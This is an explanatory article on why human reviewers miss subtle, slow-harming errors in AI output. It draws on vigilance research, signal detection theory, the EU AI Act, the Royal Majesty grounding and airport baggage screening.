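# Human monitoring of AI systems whose errors are subtle and not immediately harmful

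## What a subtle error is and why people miss it

In human monitoring of AI systems, also called human oversight, a person checks what an AI system produces or does and can accept, correct or stop it. This reviewer may be a programmer reading AI-written code, a radiologist looking at a scan that software has already marked, or a clerk approving letters before they go out. Much of the classic research on monitoring concerns aircraft, radar and industrial plants, where a missed fault can cause an accident within minutes. AI systems now do a great deal of work in which mistakes are rare, look like competent output, and cause no immediate harm.

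*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example written for an experiment with programmers. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code by itself) has to produce a function that totals what each member of an organisation owes. The function should add approved charges, ignore cancelled charges and subtract refunds. The agent's version ignores refunds too, as if they were cancellations. If a member pays 40 euros and gets 40 euros back, the balance should be zero, but the function returns 40. The code still runs, gives sensible totals for members without refunds, and passes the automatic checks. Rerunning the supplied example may not expose the fault. Testing cancelled charges doesn't expose it either, though it seems like a careful check. Testing a charge with an equal refund reveals the fault immediately, as does reading the code carefully.

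A subtle error is a wrong output that looks plausible and causes no alarm, failed test or complaint at the time. In software, wrong code that passes the checks the reviewer can see is called a silent defect.

### Visibility, and when the harm arrives

The word "subtle" runs together two properties that can come apart: how easy the error is to see, and when its harm arrives.

How visible an error is depends on the evidence that reaches the reviewer. Dissanayake and colleagues grade their defects by visibility alone. Alongside the silent refund defect, they wrote a blatant one in which the function returns an empty result despite valid charges, the checks fail, and a comment describes the problem. The code is wrong in both cases, but only the blatant defect comes with an outside signal of the error. Such a signal can be easy to add. If the automatic checks included one refund, the silent defect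 would become blatant without any change to the function.

How soon an error causes harm is separate from how hard it is to notice. If a program suggests a plausible but wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug, the error may go unnoticed and injure a patient the same evening. A misprinted price on a web page due to go live next month is easy to notice and hasn't harmed anyone yet. The refund defect is both hard to notice and slow to cause harm.

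Slow harm can be delayed, as when a reader passes a scan as clear and the tumour becomes apparent a year later. It can be spread out, as when a hiring tool slightly lowers the score of every applicant from one group and no single applicant can tell from a rejection that anything went wrong. It can also build up. If the billing function loses track of 600 refunds a month at 15 euros each, no member loses much, but after a year the accounts are wrong by 108,000 euros. These errors differ from harmless ones, such as a function that mishandles dates in the year 2400. But a reviewer who accepts either the refund defect or the date defect sees nothing happen afterwards.

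Late harm also deprives reviewers of feedback they could learn from, because they don't find out soon enough whether a past judgement was right. If code crashes, the programmer learns something that afternoon. But a programmer who approved the refund defect appears to have a clean record, and may well become more confident in the agent as a result.

When harm is spread out, there may be no single output that is visibly wrong. A score that is two points too low may be well within the range a fair assessor could give, so the error shows only in the average over thousands of applicants. A reviewer who looks at one piece of work could catch the refund defect, but probably not a small bias across many scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing human oversight, separates real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects single outputs, from systemic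 oversight, in which somebody watches a system's behaviour over many tasks and redesigns or retrains it. Its example of a problem for systemic oversight is fairness between groups.

### Tired, trusting, or led

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, describes three problems that arise when people monitor automated systems: vigilance decrement, automation complacency and automation bias. They have different causes and lead people to miss errors in different places, but discussions of AI often use the terms interchangeably.

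The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The classic demonstration is Norman Mackworth's clock experiment, published in 1948, which grew out of a request from the Royal Air Force. Participants watched a hand move in small equal steps around a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional longer jump. According to a chapter from the National Academies Press, the accuracy of detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more gradually. Time on the task was enough to cause this, since there was no machine giving advice and no record of good performance to encourage misplaced trust. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reports that Mackworth found a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance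 could reduce or even abolish the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has performed correctly for a while. One regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues examined the system's work at first, but once it was evidently doing a good job, thought, "I can offload this. Let it do it." *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of any failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then did worse than people doing the task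 by hand.

The same work gives the usual conditions for calling someone complacent: the person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers. Unless somebody can say how often the reviewer should have looked, there is no way to tell a complacent reviewer from one who looked often enough but missed an error by bad luck.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people fail to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, where people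 do something wrong because the automation advised it. A programmer reviewing the billing function makes an omission error if they see the checks pass and look no further. If they had meant to subtract refunds, but delete the subtraction after reading the agent's confident note that refunds need no special handling, they make a commission error.

Researchers had long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap, with attention as the common factor. Complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that automation bias, which others had explained as an ordinary shortcut in decision-making, depends on similar attentional processes. If that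 is right, a reviewer can miss an error without ever deciding that the machine is correct, because their attention is elsewhere and they don't examine the contrary evidence.

They found that experts show complacency and automation bias as novices do, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that working in teams does not reliably protect against these effects. The conclusion about training is strong, but it rests on studies from before 2010, when nobody was reviewing the work of a coding agent. Even so, anyone who proposes to solve the problem with a warning notice needs to show that it would work.

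An employer with a complete log of the errors that reviewers missed could begin to tell vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias apart. Misses that increase towards the end of a shift and decrease after a break suggest a vigilance decrement. Misses that follow long runs of correct output, or that fall on days when reviewers had other work, suggest complacency, whatever the hour. To identify automation bias, the employer needs to check whether reviewers judge a case worse when they see the AI's wrong answer than when they judge it unaided. The three problems need different remedies. Shorter shifts are a sensible answer to fatigue but do little for a fully awake programmer who approves a function because the last forty were fine. A fair amount of AI review is more like that programmer's situation than like the Mackworth clock test.

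The log would be hard to come by, of course, since a subtle error is precisely one that nobody recorded.

### How a perfectly attentive reviewer misses nine errors in ten

According to signal detection theory, even a reviewer free of fatigue, complacency and bias would catch fewer subtle errors than most people would guess. *The vigilance decrement* traces the theory to work by Tanner and Swets in 1954 and describes how vigilance researchers adopted it in the early 1960s.

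One way to model a reviewer is to assume that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap because some correct code looks odd and some incorrect code looks fine. Two quantities describe the reviewer in this model. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer calls an output wrong. With a lower criterion, the reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, which are objections to correct work. Reducing both missed errors and false alarms requires greater sensitivity.

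Where should the criterion sit? Write p for the share of outputs that are wrong. At any given level of suspicion, accepting the output risks a miss, and the expected cost of that is p, times the likelihood of seeing this much suspicion if the output is wrong, times the cost of a miss. Objecting risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p), times the likelihood of this much suspicion if the output is right, times the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should object as soon as accepting becomes the more expensive choice. Rearranging gives the ideal criterion as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this level of suspicion must be for a wrong output than for a right one:

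likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, so that (1 − p)/p is 99. Suppose also that d′ is 2, a respectable value, which means the average wrong output looks two standard deviations more suspicious than the average right one. Assume that suspicion is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for wrong and right outputs.

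If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the criterion is a likelihood ratio of 1. That point lies halfway between the average suspicion aroused by correct outputs and the average aroused by wrong ones, and about 84% of wrong outputs lie above it. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion is 99. The reviewer must then flag an output only when suspicion is at least 3.3 standard deviations above the average for correct outputs, which is also far above the average for wrong outputs. About 10% of wrong outputs reach that threshold.

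Over 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, the two ideal reviewers do as follows. The unit of cost is one false alarm.

| | A miss costs 99 times a false alarm | A miss costs the same as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 100 | 84 | 10 |
| Correct outputs called wrong, of 9,900 | about 1,570 | about 5 |
| Total cost with the ideal reviewer | about 3,140 | about 95 |
| Total cost of accepting everything | 9,900 | 100 |

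In the bottom rows of the right-hand column, where the stakes are low, the best possible reviewer with this sensitivity lowers the total cost only from 100 to 95, before counting the reviewer's pay. Approving everything unread is almost as good. A person who lets nine out of ten errors through may therefore be paying attention, and may be responding reasonably to how rare the errors are and how low the stakes appear.

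Rarity alone also makes a reviewer miss a larger share of errors. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is still 2, the ideal reviewer catches 46% of errors when a tenth of outputs are wrong, 10% when one in a hundred is wrong, and less than 1% when one in a thousand is. A reasonable reviewer's catch rate therefore falls as the AI system improves. The number of missed errors still falls, from about 540 in 10,000 outputs to about 90 and then to about 10, so a poor catch rate is not by itself a sign that things have deteriorated. People do seem to shift in this direction. In a 1969 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* recounts, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc between 2% and 36%. Correct detections and false alarms both rose with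 that share, as expected if people demand less evidence for something common. This shift makes people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect and has been studied closely in airport security.

The calculation also suggests that better tools could help. If d′ rises from 2 to 3, with misses and false alarms still weighted equally and the error rate still at 1%, the ideal reviewer catches about 49% of errors instead of 10%. Better evidence, such as a test that includes a refund, could produce this gain without reviewers becoming more conscientious.

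The model leaves out much about real reviewers, starting with fatigue. It treats sensitivity and criterion as fixed, but Mackworth's participants changed over the two hours. Researchers have disagreed about which of the two quantities changes since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found a loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested the same year that watchers stop paying attention for stretches. That would lower both detections and false alarms, and would be hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Some early researchers proposed that slow tasks mainly shift the criterion and fast ones reduce sensitivity, though *The vigilance decrement* reports recent challenges to the role of sensitivity.

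Misjudged costs matter more for subtle errors. The formula uses the true cost of a miss and the true error rate, but a reviewer has only impressions of both. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, but the reviewer treats the costs as equal because the harm will fall next year on people they will never meet. The total cost over the 10,000 outputs is then about 8,940 instead of 3,140, and the review loses most of its value. Without feedback, nothing corrects the reviewer's misjudgment. Each undetected error also makes the AI look more reliable than it is, which lowers the reviewer's estimate of p and raises the criterion further. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one programmer explained a lack of effort by saying that the tasks "felt low stakes". That was true of a laboratory exercise, but work on a real billing system may feel the same.

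Reviewers also have to put effort into finding reasons for suspicion, by rereading the specification or inventing a test. The model leaves this out and treats suspicion as something that arrives with the output. If a proper check takes ten minutes and one output in a hundred is wrong, even a check that never fails takes nearly 17 hours of work for each error it finds. That might be worthwhile for the refund defect but clearly isn't for a wrong label on an internal chart, and the reviewer has to decide which is more likely before doing the work that would settle it. This also makes the norm in the definition of complacency hard to specify, because a reviewer who looks careless may have made a sound judgement about where ten minutes should go, or may have based that judgement on wrong estimates.

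### Why there is a reviewer at all

Organisations have people check AI output partly because the law increasingly requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. High-risk systems include software for selecting job applicants and for evaluating students. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as mitigating the residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. If so, reviewers have to catch the errors that tests and filters failed to stop, and many of those errors are bound to be subtle.

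The article mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Awareness is a modest remedy, since the evidence Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed indicates that instructions do not prevent automation bias. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment now in force postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

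Ben Green objected to rules of this kind before the Act passed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he argued that policymakers require human checks even though the evidence does not show that people can perform them. In his view, these requirements offer superficial protection and make it easier to adopt a doubtful algorithm. Gaube and colleagues, who want oversight to work, concede much of this. They cite Green for the possibility that oversight is beyond human ability in some settings, and they warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

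The objection is strongest against laws that treat a reviewer's presence as the safeguard, but it does not establish that reviewers fail everywhere. According to Gaube and colleagues, the value of error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, what the overseer is capable of, and whether the available interventions work. These all vary between jobs. A programmer with a refund test on the screen, for example, does not need unusual powers of attention. Green proposes placing the burden on the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm should first justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit the case to democratic review.

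## Cockpits and a ship's bridge: monitoring where failure is severe

An airline pilot spends most of a long flight watching an autopilot that almost never goes wrong. This resembles checking a competent AI system, but the pilot has far more help. Each of the two pilots has a set of flight instruments with its own sensors, and a standby set helps settle disagreements between the two sets. Alarms sound if the autopilot disconnects, or if the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude or gets too close to the ground.

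Airlines also divide the work between the pilots. One flies or manages the autopilot, while the other, the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and speaks up about deviations. Procedures require call-outs at set moments, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. This gives the monitoring pilot something specific to look for at a known time, and the other pilot can notice if the call-out doesn't come.

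Pilots must first earn a licence and qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. They return regularly to a simulator, where instructors make engines and instruments fail. They can also report their own mistakes, including ones that harmed nobody. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system for such reports, which offers pilots some protection from penalties. Other crews can then learn from a near miss and change what they do.

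### Monitoring fails even with this help

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure complacency as a loss of performance. Forty people did a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between the two every ten minutes.

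After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it changed. Changes in reliability gave people a reason to look again. Some people in the constant group had a routine that performed poorly throughout, so it seems that a bad record was not enough to keep people checking.

In a second experiment, system monitoring was the subjects' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This fits the view that complacency comes from competition for attention. It also suggests that offices could improve the review of AI output by not asking people to do it in between their other duties. But the routine failed far more often than a good autopilot or coding agent does, because researchers needed enough failures in half an hour to count the misses. Mackworth's participants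 also had only one task, with rarer signals, and they still got worse at detecting them.

In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in a simulator and asked them what they were thinking about. In the laboratory, volunteers' monitoring declines steadily over a long watch, but the pilots' did not. The pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them, and when nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered a great deal. They often saved their daydreaming for stretches when it would do little harm, but if no such stretch came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things then too.

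This makes the obvious advice about distractions less promising, because removing other work helps with the first problem but may make the second worse. The pilots were also rationing their attention sensibly, which they could do because a flight has predictable quiet periods. A stack of AI-written letters has no such periods, since the wrong letter may come at any point.

### Bainbridge's ironies

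Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, had explained much of this a decade before the 1993 experiment. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) begins with the designer who considers human operators unreliable and therefore automates as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes cause new problems. The operator is also left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest situations.

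The operator is left with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and researchers have since measured a similar loss in doctors. The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Someone who has been controlling a plant all morning already has that understanding, but someone who has been watching a screen must develop it when there is least time. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills.

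Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Adding an alarm means that somebody must notice if it fails, and an operator who has relied on a working alarm for years is badly placed to do so. Managers may make operators keep a written log to force them to look at the readings, but Bainbridge said that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

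Her next point applies most directly to AI. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, or weighs them faster, the operator can't follow each decision. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and a result with a subtle error does.

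Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to control. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get no practice from ordinary work. Employers are unlikely to welcome the second conclusion, because they usually buy automation to spend less on people.

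Her argument is strongest where the operator must take over a running process at short notice. Many office reviewers never have to do that. A clerk who doubts a letter can put it aside until tomorrow. Her points about monitoring and loss of skill still apply to the clerk. Someone who no longer writes letters may slowly lose the sense of what a good one contains.

### Thirty-four hours off course

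The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. There were 1,509 people on board, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about 7 million dollars.

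Within an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also had an output for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

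The autopilot took its position from this receiver. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to label dead-reckoning data as invalid and assumed that other equipment would read the label. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or repeat the same position. Instead, the autopilot received plausible, changing coordinates and kept steering by them.

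The autopilot did have a check for bad position data. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if that differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This worked well as long as the GPS position came from satellites. After the cable came loose, the receiver and the autopilot were doing the same calculation from the same compass and speed log, so their positions stayed almost identical as both became more and more wrong.

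The wind pushed the ship west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles in 34 hours, an average of half a nautical mile an hour, or about 15 metres a minute. For most of the voyage the ship was in open ocean, where being ten miles off course did no harm and nothing visible from the window would have revealed it. The error was subtle and built up gradually, and its harm became severe at the end.

The officers had several chances to discover it:

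- Each officer plotted the ship's position every hour by copying coordinates from the GPS receiver, whose screen was showing "SOL" and "DR". They knew what the letters meant. None of them recalled seeing the letters on this voyage.
- A second, independent receiver used Loran-C, a system based on radio stations on land. The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they had compared the two, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks, since regular comparison should have exposed the discrepancy.
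- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a target on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he saw no need to, because the electronic map showed the ship on course.
- From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which the investigators later traced to Nantucket. These lights are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
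- The next buoy never appeared. The second officer told the ship's master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.
- The depth alarm was set to zero, a setting the crew used in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously. At the usual 3 metres it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

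A few minutes after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged that too.

The officers explained away only two of these cues, the wrong buoy and the missing buoy. In both cases an officer checked the ship's position on the electronic map, although the map's position was what needed checking. Nobody took in the letters on the GPS screen, so nobody had to explain them away. Much as in Bainbridge's example of the written log, the officers copied numbers from the screen without noticing what else it showed. The finished chart looked like a second source of evidence, but it only repeated the GPS readings.

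The master's checks had the same weakness. He repeatedly telephoned and visited the bridge, asked about each buoy, and looked at both the chart and the map. This was conscientious by most standards, but everything he looked at came from the GPS receiver, and he otherwise relied on what his officers told him. He did not learn that nobody had visually confirmed the first buoy, or that lookouts had seen strange lights.

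The crew had also learned to look for the wrong sign of trouble. GPS reception had failed before, usually for a few minutes, and these failures had generally set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump about. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on this alarm instead of reading the receiver's status. When the map moved smoothly and no alarm sounded, they probably saw no reason to doubt a system that had worked well for three and a half years.

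The investigators ruled out fatigue, as the second officer had slept for about seven hours and then taken a two-hour nap. Complacency and automation bias fit the facts better. The NTSB found that the officers were "sailing the map display". It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on what he had heard. The design made the error subtle, but the officers could still have detected it. Ordinary seamanship, such as identifying a buoy before steering by it, would have prevented the accident even with the faulty equipment.

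STN Atlas had warned in its manual that the navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and suggested also automating the supervision as the next stage of development. On this voyage, the automated supervision compared two identical calculations.

### Two remedies, and the errors they leave

If long stretches of automation make people stop checking, handing the task back to them from time to time might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a similar flight simulation. At first, everyone was poor at detecting failures in the automation that monitored the engines. Halfway through three half-hour sessions, some of them took over the monitoring task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than a comparison group whose automation had run without a break. Handing the task back helped whether the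 researchers did it regardless of performance or only for people who had been monitoring badly.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates these effects on a computer. It treats this remedy as empirically well understood and aims to supply a theory to explain it. But the evidence comes from simulator sessions of an hour and a half, which can't show whether the benefit would last for months in an office or whether an employer would accept the cost. An accounts department could still ask its staff to prepare one batch in every twenty by hand, and it would also learn something about their skills.

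The other remedy is to let people experience the automation's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with a process-control simulation in which a decision aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Experiencing the aid's rare failures made people check its recommendations more, though not completely. A separate experiment from the same Berlin group shows more clearly which errors remain. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced the aid missing a fault during training, while the others only heard that it might fail.

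People who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, because they had learned that something might be wrong even when no alarm sounded. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses as the other group, and still made commission errors by acting on wrong advice. They had learned about the particular failure they had met, but had not become more sceptical in general.

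A coding agent or letter-writing system nearly always gives the reviewer some output to accept, so its errors resemble a wrong diagnosis more than a missing alarm. There is reason to think wrong diagnoses are worse. In another process-control experiment, people used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. It stopped giving advice to one group and gave wrong advice to the other. Both groups performed worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Training for AI reviewers should therefore include convincing wrong outputs of the types they will meet at work, since watching the tool crash would teach them little that they need.

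Even a little experience of failure may have a large effect on people who monitor automation. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. They report that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. This is encouraging for trainers, who can arrange failures, but less so for ordinary work, where the effect depends on somebody noticing that the system has failed.

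### What an office has in place of a cockpit

The *Royal Majesty* operated in an industry with alarms, licences and accident investigators. The table compares its officers' situation after the cable came loose with that of an airline pilot and that of someone reviewing AI office work. The entries for pilots and office reviewers describe typical conditions, which vary between workplaces.

| | Pilot monitoring an autopilot | Officers of the *Royal Majesty* | Reviewer of AI office work |
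|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Sounds for many known faults and dangerous states | One second of chirps; the position alarm stayed silent | Rare for an output that is well formed but wrong |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds or minutes for most deviations | None in open ocean; strange lights after more than 31 hours | Weeks or months, and often never |
| Known right answer | Assigned altitude, route and speed | Available from Loran-C, buoys and water depth | Often unknown until somebody redoes the work |
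| Cost of a miss, as the reviewer sees it | A crash, with the reviewer on board | A grounding, with the reviewer on board | A small loss to a stranger, at some later date |
| Volume | One flight and a limited set of readings | One voyage and an hourly position | Dozens or hundreds of separate items a day |
| Training | Licence, course on the aircraft type, repeated practice with failures | Licence, then on-the-job training with little practice in malfunctions | Often a short introduction to the tool |

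The ship's officers were closer to the office reviewer than to the pilot in the alarms and feedback they received. The stakes were severe and they had few readings to check, yet the error lasted for 34 hours. High stakes and a regulated industry therefore do not protect people from subtle errors. It matters more whether the error produces a signal that reaches somebody in time. The officers were still better off than most office reviewers, because a glance at the Loran-C would have shown them the error.

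The harm a miss would cause probably has some effect. The ideal criterion depends partly on it, and pilots have an obvious personal reason to set theirs low. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied how errors affect trust when the stakes differ. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and each saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system raised one false alarm, which was either mild or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Other groups saw no error. Everyone then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

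Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 compared with no error. The drop in the social media setting was 0.55, which was not statistically significant.

Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive late, severe errors more readily when the stakes are low. That may be true, but their evidence is weak. The setting had no significant overall effect on trust. Trust fell significantly in one setting and non-significantly in the other, which doesn't establish that the two drops differ. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. In the social media setting, two groups who saw no errors differed by 0.27, more than the overall difference between severe and mild errors.

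The timing result is more relevant here. People judged the system partly by how recently it had made a mistake, although its record was the same in every group that saw an error. The errors were visible, and the study measured how people felt about the system afterwards, not whether they caught its next mistake. Subtle errors that go unnoticed don't affect trust in this way, so if a reviewer last noticed a mistake in March, their trust may have recovered by June even if the system has been wrong every week in between.

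Offices can adopt several aviation measures fairly easily. The simplest is to make systems fail obviously. If an AI tool loses its connection to the current price list and falls back on last year's, it should display a warning that stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. After the grounding, the NTSB asked manufacturers for continuous alarms that a person must silence. It also recommended formally studying, before installation, how each component could fail and what would follow. Both measures are possible for invoicing software. They work for faults that leave a trace inside the system, such as missing data, but do nothing about an AI system that has every input it needs and misunderstands the instructions.

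Redundant checks carry over to AI monitoring only if they are independent. If the agent that wrote the faulty billing function also writes its tests, and it assumes that refunds need no special handling, the tests will contain the same assumption. They will pass for much the same reason that the ship's position alarm stayed silent. A test written by somebody who has read only the billing rules is more independent, as the Loran-C receiver was. An AI-written summary of an AI-written report adds little as a check because it relies on the report, much as the officers' hourly chart relied on the GPS.

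Reviewers of AI output could adapt call-outs with very little effort. Before opening the system's answer, the reviewer writes down what should be in it, such as a rough total, the number of customers affected, or a clause that the contract must contain. This makes omissions noticeable, as the second buoy's absence should have been. The method requires work with predictable features, so it suits invoices better than strategy memos.

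A second reviewer is harder to justify. Two pilots share one aircraft for a few hours, but a second reader for every AI output doubles the labour. Teams are also prone to automation bias, as the master and his officers were. If an office pays for a second reader, that person should see the original material but not the first reader's verdict.

Licensing and regular simulator checks depend on a stable task and on examples with known answers. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so an airline can build a good simulator and keep using it. AI systems change every few months, so practice errors from last year's version may prepare reviewers for mistakes that the current version no longer makes. An office can still save the real errors it finds and use them for practice, as long as it keeps adding new ones.

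Incident reporting depends most heavily on conditions that offices lack. Pilots can report a mistake only if they know about it, and alarms, air traffic controllers and recorded flight data help them find out. The error on the *Royal Majesty* came to light when the ship ran aground on a shoal, and investigators could then trace it to a loose cable. A confidential reporting line for AI errors would collect only the ones that somebody noticed. To find the others, an organisation has to look for them, for example by having someone redo a random sample of approved work from scratch.

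## Airport baggage screening: rare targets and planted test images

A baggage screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags to decide which ones need a second search. Almost every bag is harmless. If the screener misses a knife, its owner has no reason to report it, so the screener doesn't learn of the mistake. Someone who approves the output of a reliable AI system is in much the same position, although a missed bomb could do far more immediate harm than an error in an AI-written letter.

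Screeners can recognise many homemade bombs by their power source, trigger or detonator, but according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, explosives without these parts often look like a harmless organic mass. Researchers have measured how often people miss rare targets, and many airports insert test images of them to keep screeners alert.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

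In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that mimicked X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

In another experiment, people looked for several kinds of target at once. They missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. A reviewer who regularly catches one type of error may therefore still miss a rarer one.

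Data from a mobile game about airport screening show an even larger gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of this gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

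Professional screeners are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe's group later tested newly trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), who found a larger share of the targets when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Godwin (2009) also found this prevalence effect in airport screeners.

Some of the best evidence from real working conditions comes from hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans together. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic, according to the summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Part of this difference may be because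 a false alarm in the test session had no consequences for a patient.

### Why rarity causes misses

Rare targets could lower people's sensitivity, make their criterion for reporting a threat stricter, or make them stop searching sooner. Researchers can distinguish these explanations because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits, while people who stop early answer "no threat" faster and look at fewer objects.

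Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people apply a stricter criterion for reporting one and search for less time. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that hits and false alarms both fall. People also decide sooner that an image contains no target, and look at fewer objects in each image.

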